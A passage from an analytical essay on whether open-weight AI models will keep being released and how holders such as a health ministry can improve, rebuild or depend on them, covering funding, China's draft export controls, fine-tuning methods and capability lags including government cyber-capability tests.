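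Developers have found some ways around this. Moonshot AI and Z.ai, a Chinese company that makes the GLM models, sell subscriptions to coding services, and demand is high even though the models are free. Most people would rather pay for a cheap, convenient service than figure out how to run a very large model. Some developers are also trying licences that give them a share of the revenue other companies earn from their models. Lambert calls these licences experiments and thinks much depends on whether they succeed.

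The other way to pay for an open model is to make money from something else. Nvidia makes the chips that run most AI models, and every company that builds its own service on a free model is a potential customer for more chips. Lambert cites reports that Nvidia is spending $26 billion on its open-model effort. A company like Meta, with large profits from advertising, could publish a strong model to weaken competitors that depend on selling tokens. In the earlier essay, Lambert considered Nvidia the only company with an obvious lasting reason to be open. Amazon, which has released the open-weight model Ergo, now seems to have one too, since it rents out computers and can profit when customers run free models on them.

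Support of this kind lasts only as long as it suits the company's main business. In a third essay, which the site 4o4-ai summarises, Lambert says Nvidia might pull back if its models start to compete too well with those of its largest chip customers, if competition in the chip market leaves it with less cash to spend, or if its models become good enough to be worth keeping closed. He considers Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai financially precarious if they keep releasing their best models, and expects investors to put pressure on Chinese start-ups first. By contrast, he expects OpenAI, Google, Thinking Machines and Arcee AI to keep publishing many smaller models that customers can adapt to narrow tasks.

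The evidence so far doesn't show the contraction that Lambert predicts. Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Mistral all published models with a trillion weights or more in 2026. Lambert concedes that he hasn't seen many signs of companies leaving, and that those that have stopped training large open models, such as Databricks and the Chinese start-up 01.ai, look like anomalies. His argument is about the next few years, in which either Nvidia's spending has to pay off or another open developer has to find profits on the scale of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. In *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, he says open models will most likely take a different path from closed ones and concentrate on efficiency and specialised work. That might suit a ministry that mainly wants help with referral letters, but probably not one that wants advice on difficult diagnoses.

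As a remedy, Lambert proposes a consortium in which many companies that depend on open models jointly pay to train them. He developed the idea after a conversation with Percy Liang, a Stanford professor who leads Marin, an open model-building project. Nvidia already runs a coalition around its Nemotron models, but one company pays for it, and a consortium is meant to avoid that dependence on a single funder. Lambert admits that training a model takes close focus and is poorly suited to being run by committee. He still thinks a consortium is inevitable because costs are rising and more and more companies need the models.

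If the consortium publishes its weights, a company that contributed nothing gets the same model as one that paid $50 million. Each company would therefore like the others to pay, so the consortium isn't inevitable even if they all need the model. It would have a better chance if members got something extra, such as influence over the training data, support for their languages or access to the model some months before its release.

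### When the next release needs a government's permission

Since June 2026 Chinese officials have been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that the options went as far as barring public release. The proposal that emerged in October was much milder.

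On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed, in *Announcement No. 48* (2026), adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Companies may not export a prohibited technology, and need a licence to export a restricted one. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The announcement excludes any technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. The proposed controls therefore do not cover Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8, but may cover their successors.

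Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, gave examples of the numerical limits in Wallstreetcn's *What Is the "China AI Ban" About?*: more than 10^26 computing operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and capability ranked in the global top ten.

It matters a great deal how these tests combine. Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model, with 2.4 trillion weights, is over the parameter limit. But it uses only about 95 billion of them for each token, and a common rule of thumb puts pre-training at six operations per active weight per token. To reach the computing limit, Alibaba would have had to train it on roughly this much text:

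10^26 ÷ (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion tokens

That is more than eleven times the 15 trillion tokens used for the first Apertus, although post-training would add some operations. A successor of the same size would count as restricted if passing any one limit were enough, but it might well not if it had to pass all of them. Unlike the other limits, the top-ten test changes as the field advances. A model drops out once enough others have overtaken it, so at any given time the test covers the Chinese models that a foreign holder would most want.

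Whatever a model's size, the draft would bar developers from exporting it if it was trained on China's "core data", and would require a licence if it was trained on "important data". Chinese law uses both categories for data that bears on national security. The health records of a large population could conceivably fall into one of them, so the rules could affect a health ministry that hopes for a specialised Chinese model trained on such records.

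*Ministry of Commerce Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue* (2026) says that, under the draft, companies releasing AI technology as open source would qualify for automatic licences and could in most cases go ahead as soon as they had filed. It adds that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. If the final rules keep these terms for open-source releases, they will probably delay few of them. But companies would still need a licence, and the government could later grant licences less readily.

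Among other kinds of access, the draft is stricter about the one a holder would prefer. Foreigners could use a restricted model through an API, website or app without the developer needing an export licence, but the developer can switch those services off. Installing the same model on a customer's machines abroad would count as an export. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that Beijing wants to oversee such installations more closely. A foreign ministry that negotiated a private installation of an unpublished Chinese model would need Beijing's approval as well as the developer's.

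Until a revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies. This applies when they transfer ownership abroad or license a technology for foreign use, and when a foreign owner takes control of it. On the registration form, they must give the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. These details suit a contract with one customer better than a file that anyone can download, but on 22 October Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed open releases and overseas licensing. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the account's assurance that AI companies could carry on with their commercial work "as usual".

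Two registrations within a week are good evidence that Beijing did not intend the interim system as a ban. They are weaker evidence about the permanent system, since registering an export is easier than getting a licence for it. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and registration remains compulsory until the ministries put a final version into force. The ministry also says it will keep adjusting the catalogue and remove technologies that are no longer advanced, so an old model may become easier to export just as foreign users lose interest in it.

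The ministry explains the draft mainly as a response to misuse, such as AI that writes malicious code, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links it to competition with Washington. Some observers have looked for a motive in domestic politics, but Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that fear of dissidents using open models is unlikely to cause a clampdown, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to reach large numbers of people in China. Concerns about misuse and competition grow as models improve, so they are more likely than fear of dissent to affect the best future releases. Gradient Flow doesn't expect Chinese open models to disappear, but recommends no longer assuming that every future release will be open.

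The holder's own government can interfere too. US officials have floated measures against Chinese models that include emergency economic powers, according to Just Security's *Regulate Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*. If the holder's country took similar steps, a ministry there could be unable to use the next Chinese model even if its weights were free to download.

### Many suppliers and shared causes

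A supporter of open weights could accept all this and still think it unimportant. Hospitals have no claim on next year's syringes from any particular factory, but they rarely worry about it because other factories make syringes. Mistral released the trillion-weight Large 4 in October 2026, Amazon had released Ergo by early December, and Z.ai's GLM models are among those companies most often adapt for their own use. These developers are in three countries and make their money in different ways. Meta's withdrawal is good evidence for this view, because it removed the best-known Western supplier and users turned to others. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* reports that DeepSeek and Qwen now dominate worldwide adoption of open-weight models.

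The reply is strong, but its strength depends on whether developers would stop for separate reasons. Suppose there are five developers, and each has an 80% chance of continuing to release models over some period. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five stop is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or about 0.03%

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance of some event that would stop all of them at once, and that the original odds apply if it doesn't happen. The chance that all five stop becomes

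0.1 + (0.9 × 0.00032) = 0.1003, or about 10%

The risk is now more than 300 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding more developers of the same kind would hardly reduce it, as the other cases in the table show.

| Developers | Shared cause | Chance that all stop |
|---|---|---|
| Five | None | 0.03% |
| Ten | None | 0.00001% |
| Five | 10% chance of stopping all five | 10% |
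| Ten | 10% chance of stopping all ten | 10% |
| Five | 10% chance of stopping three of them | 0.4% |

All these numbers are invented, but the last row suggests that a planner should look for suppliers the shared event wouldn't affect. If that event is a Chinese export ban and two of the five developers are outside China, the risk falls from 10% to 0.4%. Adding five more developers subject to the ban would help much less.

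A Chinese ban would not affect Mistral or Amazon, so the current spread of suppliers gives real protection against it. Rising training costs are more worrying because they affect every developer, although a company that sells chips or cloud services can bear them longer than a start-up. A serious attack carried out with an open-weight model might lead several governments to restrict releases together. Nobody has good figures for any of these risks, and 10% could be far too high or too low. But 0.03% is certainly too low, since it would be right only if the five companies had no shared exposure to chip prices, investor sentiment or the law.

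The calculation also covers only the case where every developer stops. A ministry could be badly off well before that, because the last remaining supplier might publish only small models, neglect the ministry's language or attach terms the ministry cannot accept. A ministry that has built its service around one developer's models also needs that particular developer to continue. If the 80% applied to each year separately, the chance of that developer continuing for five years would be about 33%.

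An essay in Lawfare compares China's open models with the cheap telecommunications equipment that Chinese companies supplied to poorer countries twenty years ago. Ethiopia came to depend on its network, and needed years and a second supplier, also Chinese, to recover its bargaining position. The comparison is a little unfair to open weights, because a downloaded model keeps running without the developer's engineers, but it applies better to upgrades. A country that has trained its staff and built its software around one family of models will find it costly to switch if the next model in that family isn't released.

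### Turning expectations into commitments

Many countries are already exposed to this problem. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects, 50 of them large language models, in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Of the 40 that disclose how they build their models, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both. So 23 of the 40 depend at least partly on somebody else's release, and will need another one if they want a better base.

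A government could ask a developer to promise future access, but such agreements are often too weak to count as commitments. The memorandum of understanding that Britain signed with OpenAI in July 2025, for instance, is not legally binding. A stronger agreement would specify which future models it covers, when the government gets them, and whether it gets the weights or only an account on the developer's service. With only an account, the government would be as exposed as Anthropic's customers were in June 2026.

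The developer's government would also have to be involved, because no company can promise to break its own country's export law. A treaty or an advance export licence could solve this problem. China's draft contains a basic version of this idea. The ministry spokesperson promised easier exports for joint work on building AI capacity among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China has promoted. Membership might make a country more likely to get the next Chinese model, but it wouldn't oblige any company to train or share one.

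A supply contract can be more exact. The ministry could pay a developer an annual fee to receive the weights of each new model within, say, three months of its launch, with a right to keep using them after the contract ends. It could also require the developer to deposit the weights with an independent escrow agent, who would hand them over if the company went bankrupt or refused to deliver. Software buyers have used escrow for decades. But an agent can hold only weights that exist. If the developer stops training large models, the ministry can recover money but not a model, so the contract should set compensation high enough to pay for a move to another supplier. A single health ministry may not have the bargaining power to get these terms, though several buying together might.

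Countries that want to decide whether they get the next model have to pay for training it. Swiss public institutions have trained and published a capable model, Apertus, though it is not at the frontier. Ten countries contributing $50 million each would have $500 million, which is in the range that a leading system costs to develop from scratch. Their founding agreement could require that every member receive the weights. They would still have to buy chips from abroad and compete with private companies for staff. They would also need to commit their contributions for several training runs in advance. Otherwise a few members could leave after the first model, and the rest would again have one model and no assurance of another.

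## Whether a holder can improve the model without its developer

A ministry with no claim on the next model can still try to improve the one it has. Several companies built substantially better products in 2026 by training open-weight models further. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has remarked that holders can use a model but not improve it, which is wrong if taken literally. It is less clear how long these companies could keep making such improvements if the original developer never released anything again.

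The table lists the main options, roughly in order of how much of the model they can change.

| Method | What it needs | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts and tools | Staff time, good documents, some software | The weights |
| Fine-tuning | Good examples or tasks that someone can grade, and some accelerators | Most of the model's general knowledge, and its design |
| Continued pre-training | Billions of tokens of new text, many accelerators, and tests for lost skills | What the model has already read, and most of its design |
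| Distillation | A stronger model, and permission to train on its answers | The limit that the stronger model's ability usually sets |
| Rebuilding from scratch | The training data, the recipe and the full cost of training | Nothing, in principle |

### Prompts, tools and fine-tuning

The cheapest method doesn't change the weights. The ministry can write better instructions, connect the model to a searchable store of current treatment guidelines, or improve the harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. *Tenet Research Preview*, by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, reports that Kimi K3 scored 67.5% on a test of corporate-law tasks in Harvey's own harness, compared with a published score of 58.8%. Such improvements don't require open weights, though. The closed model Claude Fable 5 also did better in Harvey's harness, while GPT-5.6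 Sol did worse.

Harvey also made its own model, Tenet, by fine-tuning K3 on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks. In each one, K3 received a folder of documents and a short request from an imaginary law partner, then drafted the work. Another model graded the draft against about 50 criteria, and the training rewarded better drafts. This took about 150 NVIDIA B300 accelerators and two months.

Harvey used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Suppose one of a model's weight tables has 7,000 rows and 7,000 columns, or 49 million weights. A correction of rank 64, the size Harvey used, is the product of a 7,000-by-64 table and a 64-by-7,000 table, so the number of values to train is

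2 × 7,000 × 64 = 896,000

That is less than 2% of the original table, which makes it much easier to fine-tune a very large model.

Plushcap's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work* reports that the share of drafts meeting every criterion rose from 10.8% to 19.7% on tasks Harvey had held back from training. Tenet also beat K3 on other companies' tests of legal agents. But on the hard questions in a test of professional reasoning, the score rose only from 36.0% to 36.8%, which was not statistically significant. The fine-tuning seems to have taught K3 to do legal work more thoroughly without making it much better at difficult questions. A ministry could probably improve referral letters in a similar way, but probably not difficult diagnoses.

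A new model from the developer can bring a larger improvement. Kimi reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its own version of Harvey's benchmark, K2.6 completed none of the tasks and K3, released about three months later, completed 26.7%. The two versions use different harnesses and graders, so this gain isn't directly comparable with Harvey's nine points. Still, anyone fine-tuning K2.6 that spring would have made gains that K3 soon exceeded.

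### Continued pre-training

Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model a large body of new knowledge, such as the medical literature in the ministry's language. A holder can instead resume pre-training on new text, which can also add new abilities. In Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues taught their existing models to understand images and sound by converting both into tokens and enlarging the vocabulary. They also quadrupled the amount of text the models could take in at once, all without changing the basic design. The main danger is that a model loses old skills as it learns new ones.

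The coding company Cursor has probably taken this approach furthest. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continuing Kimi K2.5's pre-training on a very large amount of code, then using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. The resulting model scored 61.3 on Cursor's own coding test, up from 44.2 for its previous model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese* (2026) gives scores of 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

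Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already reach. If so, a holder would eventually run out of improvements. Cursor's researchers tested this by giving the model several attempts at each task and recording both the average score and the best. They expected the best score to stay flat if the training added no new ability, but both scores rose.

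This is encouraging but not decisive. Suppose the original model would solve a task once in a thousand attempts. In ten attempts, its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 1%

If training raises the success rate to one in ten, the chance becomes

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The best-of-ten score rises sharply even though the model could already find the answer on very rare occasions. An answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts is almost useless to a user.

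Composer 2.5 is better evidence that a holder can do without the developer's next release. Cursor built it on the same Kimi K2.5 weights, although Moonshot had already published K2.6. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing real software faults, the score rose from 73.7% to 79.8%, close to the 80.5% that Handy AI's *Model Drop* lists for Claude Opus 4.7 and above the 77.8% it lists for GPT-5.5. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the score rose from 61.7% to 69.3%, still well below GPT-5.5's 82.7%. Cursor kept pace with closed models in much of its field for another generation without a new base model.

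But few holders could copy Cursor. Dataconomy quotes an employee, Lee Robinson, as saying that only about a quarter of the computing for Composer 2 came from the base model, which means Cursor used roughly three times as much computing as had gone into the base. Cursor also has vast numbers of coding tasks whose solutions a computer can check, which a health ministry lacks. Robinson added that Cursor would do full pre-training in future, so even this company apparently doesn't plan to keep building on other developers' models.

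*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper project at the information company Thomson Reuters. The team started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model roughly level with the frontier of November 2025, and trained it further for law, tax and journalism. The team says the gains equal up to seven months of progress by the richest AI companies. The paper's scores allow a comparison with Kimi K3, which anyone could download by the time the paper appeared.

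| Score (%) | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 benchmarks | 73.0 | 78.5 | 75.7 |
| Same average without political neutrality | 74.0 | 77.7 | 77.6 |
| Legal work | 73.3 | 78.4 | 76.1 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | 73.5 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 66.8 |

More than a third of Thomson's average gain over Qwen comes from one test of political neutrality, on which its score rose from 51.5% to 97.3%. The change may be worthwhile, but it concerns the model's values more than its ability. Without that test, Thomson's average is level with K3's, but it is far behind K3 in coding, the one area where Chen and colleagues found that their model had become somewhat worse. Seven months therefore seems a generous overall measure, though the gains in legal work and long documents are substantial.

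The final training run for Thomson cost under $450,000, about 1% of the roughly $40 million spent on the whole project. The total included staff, experts and earlier experiments, and most of it went on research and software that the company can use again. A ministry that budgeted only for the final run would have no way to work out how that run should be done.

### Learning from a stronger model

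In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. This is often the quickest way to improve a small model, because good answers from a strong model cost much less than good answers from doctors. Chen and colleagues largely avoided distillation because it requires a stronger teacher, which the student can seldom surpass. If the teacher is closed, its provider can also forbid customers to train competing models on its answers, or withdraw the teacher.

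*Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026), from a research group at the University of Waterloo, compared models trained in this way for one narrow job, reranking search results to put the most relevant first. RankVicuna, which learned from GPT-3.5's rankings, scored 0.561 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most credit for relevant documents near the top of the first ten. RankZephyr, which is the same size but learned from GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4, scored 0.621. The two models differ in other ways too, but the better teacher probably helped.

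Lin and colleagues also tried using their own reranker as the teacher for a new copy and found no clear benefit. But Harvey used a version of this method to train GLM-5.2 on records of the model's own more thorough work, and the share of criteria the model met in reviewing company documents rose from 46.1% to 60.1%. A model can usefully learn from itself if someone can pick out its better attempts. A ministry without a stronger teacher could do the same with referral letters by having doctors choose the model's best drafts.

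### Training as a graph

Every method described so far starts from weights whose origins the holder can't see or change. Lin and colleagues formalize what is missing by representing training as a directed hypergraph, G = (V, E). Each node in V is an artifact, such as a body of text or a set of weights. Each edge in E is a computation, including its code and settings, that turns one or more artifacts into others. The graph is a hypergraph because one edge can start from several nodes.

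Under one definition, a model is "fully open and sovereign" if every node and edge upstream of it in its dependency graph is publicly available and has no proprietary dependencies. Someone with enough computing power could then build an equivalent model from the public data. The new weights needn't match the old ones exactly, since small differences in hardware can alter them, but the model should perform about as well.

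Suppose the ministry fine-tunes an open-weight model. The graph has three steps:

{C} → {M1}: the developer pre-trains a base model on a body of text, C.

{M1, P} → {M2}: the developer post-trains it on examples, P, and releases the result.

{M2, S} → {M3}: the ministry fine-tunes that release on its own data, S.

The ministry has M2, S, M3 and the last computation. It normally lacks C, P and the first two computations, and it may or may not be able to download M1. It can change S and rerun the last computation as often as it likes. But if it learns that C contained stolen patient records, it cannot remove them and rerun the first computation, and can only train M2 not to repeat the records.

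Lin and colleagues argue that an organisation that relies on fine-tuning one outside release after another will reach a "dead end" if the releases stop or no longer suit it. It can keep training its last model, but cannot rebuild it with a different data mix, training objective or design.

Chen and colleagues reply that sovereignty is a matter of degree, and that full ownership of training is too expensive for most organisations. They argue that once a holder has produced several generations from its own earlier versions, it hardly matters that somebody else made the first. The graph helps to settle part of this dispute, because C remains upstream of M4 and M5 when they are added after M3. However many generations the holder produces, it still cannot inspect or remove the original data, though it may come to depend less on the developer for better performance. Composer 2.5 supports Chen and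 colleagues on that last point, while the jump from K2.6 to K3 suggests how much a holder could miss by staying with an old base.

### Openness and sovereignty

Lin and colleagues pursue both openness and sovereignty but define them separately. Openness means that others can get the data, code and weights, while sovereignty means control over the model and what it depends on. A frontier laboratory can have sovereignty while keeping everything secret. A small university can download everything for a large, fully open model and still lack sovereignty because it can't afford to run the training.

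The difference matters for the ministry's own fine-tuning data, S. If S contains patient records, the ministry must not publish it, so M3 can never be "fully open and sovereign", even if everything else in the graph is public. But the ministry would lose no control by keeping S private. It could also get C and P from the developer under a confidentiality agreement, which would give it most of what it needed to rebuild the model without either of them publishing anything. An institution that mainly wants independence needs to be able to lawfully keep and rerun everything upstream. Public release is one way to make that possible, and it also lets outsiders check the work.

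Data written by a closed model are harder to classify. Suppose a company uses GPT-6 to write a million practice questions and publishes them with its prompts. Anyone can train on the questions, but regenerating them requires OpenAI's service. Lin and colleagues leave the classification to each organisation. They suspect that it matters whether the closed model was used once to produce a fixed dataset or is needed during training, for example to grade answers.

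Lin and colleagues' own project contains a mild case. They fine-tuned their reranker on RLHN-250K, a collection of search queries and documents in which AI models had corrected wrong relevance labels. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025), which introduced this method, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o to correct the labels and compared both models' judgments with human ones on 670 pairs. Using this data does not fit well with Lin and colleagues' statement that their recipe needs no knowledge from outside teachers, though they openly describe the relabelling.

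If OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the ministry would still have the corrected labels and could train on them again. It would lose the ability to label new data the same way, for instance in its own language. The provider's later decisions can therefore disrupt a training run that needs its live answers, but they don't affect a fixed dataset. Lin and colleagues add that a holder can inspect and delete individual examples in a dataset, which it can't do with weights. This is a fair reason to accept a public dataset as a starting point, although someone looking through a million examples may not notice a bias that all of them share.

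### What a small group can build

Gaggle, the reranker from Project Greenhouse, has about 3.2 billion weights. Lin and colleagues pre-trained its base model from scratch on 287 billion tokens, using one server with eight NVIDIA H100 accelerators. This took about 1,600 accelerator-hours, or a little over eight days. They then fine-tuned the model on one or two accelerators. Gaggle scored 0.641 on five years of a standard search test, compared with 0.393 for ordinary keyword search, 0.605 for an 8-billion-weight reranker built on Qwen3, and 0.653 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

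The result is impressive for one server, but it doesn't show that a small group can build a general assistant. The base model got 49% of questions right on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge where guessing would give 25%. Lin and colleagues accept that reranking may be an easy task for any modern model, and that the wider search agent they want to build may prove too hard for their methods. They also got slightly better results on a second set of tests by fine-tuning an existing model, MiniCPM5-2B. Pre-training their own base model gave them control with little loss of quality.

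### General models that anyone could rebuild

A fully open model would give the ministry both a general assistant and the materials to rebuild it, and test scores give a rough idea of how much capability the ministry would lose. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the 7-billion-weight version of Ai2's Olmo 3 scores 67% on MMLU, and the newer Olmo Hybrid, of similar size, scores 69%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, whose training data are secret, scores 73% with little more than half as many weights. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert concedes that the Olmo models were far from the frontier even for their size. He also thinks fully open recipes for post-training are about as far behind as they have ever been, and that the gap is growing.

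Developers are still building fully open models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) presents one with 16 billion weights that matches or beats open-weight models using a similar number of weights per token. Liang's Marin project was training a 535-billion-weight model in October 2026. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* page records a combined $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA for more models.

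Fully open models are useful even to people who will never rebuild one. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied how post-training changes the way models use what they know. It included Olmo and Apertus because their developers had published a version from each stage of training, so it could trace the changes stage by stage. A ministry whose fully open model developed a fault could search for the fault's origin in the same way and repeat the training from the last good version.

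Rebuilding the whole model costs far more. Olmo 3's largest reasoning model, with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. That is at most

1,024 × 56 × 24 ≈ 1.4 million accelerator-hours

or more than 800 times as much as Gaggle's base. If an accelerator costs $3 an hour, an illustrative price, the bill is about $4 million, plus staff, data preparation and failed attempts. A health ministry could pay that, though most university groups could not.

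The frontier is another matter. Voss, in *The Model You Cannot Fork*, cites an estimate that the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and will reach $1 billion for the most expensive run in early 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski put the growth at between two and three and a half times a year. At 2.4 times a year, the most expensive run in early 2030 would cost

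$1 billion × 2.4^3 ≈ $14 billion

Ten countries with a joint fund of $500 million could pay for half of the 2027 training run, but less than 4% of the 2030 one. Growth in training costs may slow, and better chips and methods make it steadily cheaper to match any given older model. The countries could therefore afford to build a model like Olmo 3 many times over, but it would be a good deal weaker than the Kimi K3 the ministry already has.

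## What it costs to stay with an older or weaker model

Kimi K3 was weaker than the best closed models when Moonshot AI launched it, and everyone who uses open weights faces this gap. A ministry that runs K3 also falls further behind as newer models appear, and how far depends on how often it replaces the model.

In months, the two lags simply add up. Suppose an open-weight model comes out on date D. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines its gap as D − T, where T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score. On a later date t, anyone still using the model is behind by

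t − T = (D − T) + (t − D)

which is the gap at release plus the time since release.

Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, was the first closed model to score higher, so K2.6 started five months behind. A ministry still running K2.6 on 5 December 2026 was twelve and a half months behind. K2.6 trailed the best closed model by about 6 points at its release. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, 22 points above K2.6. Epoch re-estimates its scores over time, so the later gap is approximate, but most of it clearly arose after K2.6's release, as closed models improved.

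If the gap stayed at five months and the ministry switched to a newly released open-weight model every year, it would be 5 to 17 months behind, with an average of 11. If it switched every three years, the average would be 23 months. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that users often set up an open model once, find it good enough and never replace it. For these users, the model's ageing soon matters more than the gap that most of the public argument is about.

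### How far behind new open-weight models are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its other estimates, collected in *Open-weight models*, range from three to seven months.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a long simulated attack, it got about as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap in this field had narrowed. AISI says it probably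 underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not adapt its test set-up to get the best out of them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes a similar comparison for the newer GLM-5.3.

| Who measured | When | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
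| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Following furniture assembly in photographs | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Lags measured in months are less exact than they look. Epoch's margin of error for K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score were 150, GPT-5 would have matched it in August 2025, and the lag would be more than eight months instead of five. If it were 156, the lag would be two months. An average over several models is more reliable than a figure for any one of them, and a change from three months to four is too small for a planner to rely on.

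### The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3

A week after Moonshot launched K3, and before it published the weights, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported on the model's hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests.

ExploitBench consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a flaw and tries to build a working attack in stages, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours.

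| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The 76% average comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 was still the best open-weight model the institutes had tested. GLM-5.2, the previous leader, scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average in the simulated network.

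The institutes call these results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run, and their overall rating of K3's hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone. The institutes also switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, so the table compares what the models can do, not what a subscriber would get. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contained a route designed for the attacker to find.

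Ten attempts is also a very small sample. A model that completes the attack 30% of the time would succeed at most once in about 15% of such tests, so K3's true rate could be well above one in ten. But all four rows point the same way, and K3's complete failure to gain full control on ExploitBench is hard to explain by bad luck. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar pattern. K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but had no confirmed successes on the hardest set of challenges.

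Open-weight models improved quickly after July. By September, CAISI had named GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer. In December, Britain's AISI tested K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on new simulated networks with stronger security. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) compares it with the best closed models of June.

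Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. With so few attempts, these scores amount to a tie. Mythos 5 came out in June and the K3.1 Pro weights in November, a lag of about five months, and AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra already had.

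A developer can create part of a capability gap deliberately. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before releasing the weights. Most holders of the model won't miss that skill, but a ministry might if it wanted to test its own defences.

### Whether scores flatter open models

Lambert thinks benchmark scores make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. An index averages many tests, so a model can do badly on one and still match a rival overall. Some tests are also narrow. Nearly half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, come from a single software project. Developers can also aim their training at public tests, and Lambert says Chinese developers do this slightly more than American ones because good scores help them attract money and users. In February 2026, he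 thought by far the most likely outcome was that the best open models would stay six to nine months behind the frontier.

Lambert writes in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that closed models tend to be more robust than open models with similar scores, because of qualities that are hard to measure. He therefore expects closed models to win where a person keeps bringing new problems, as an office worker does with an assistant, and open models to gain ground in repetitive automated work. He also expects closed developers to pull ahead by training on how customers use their coding tools.

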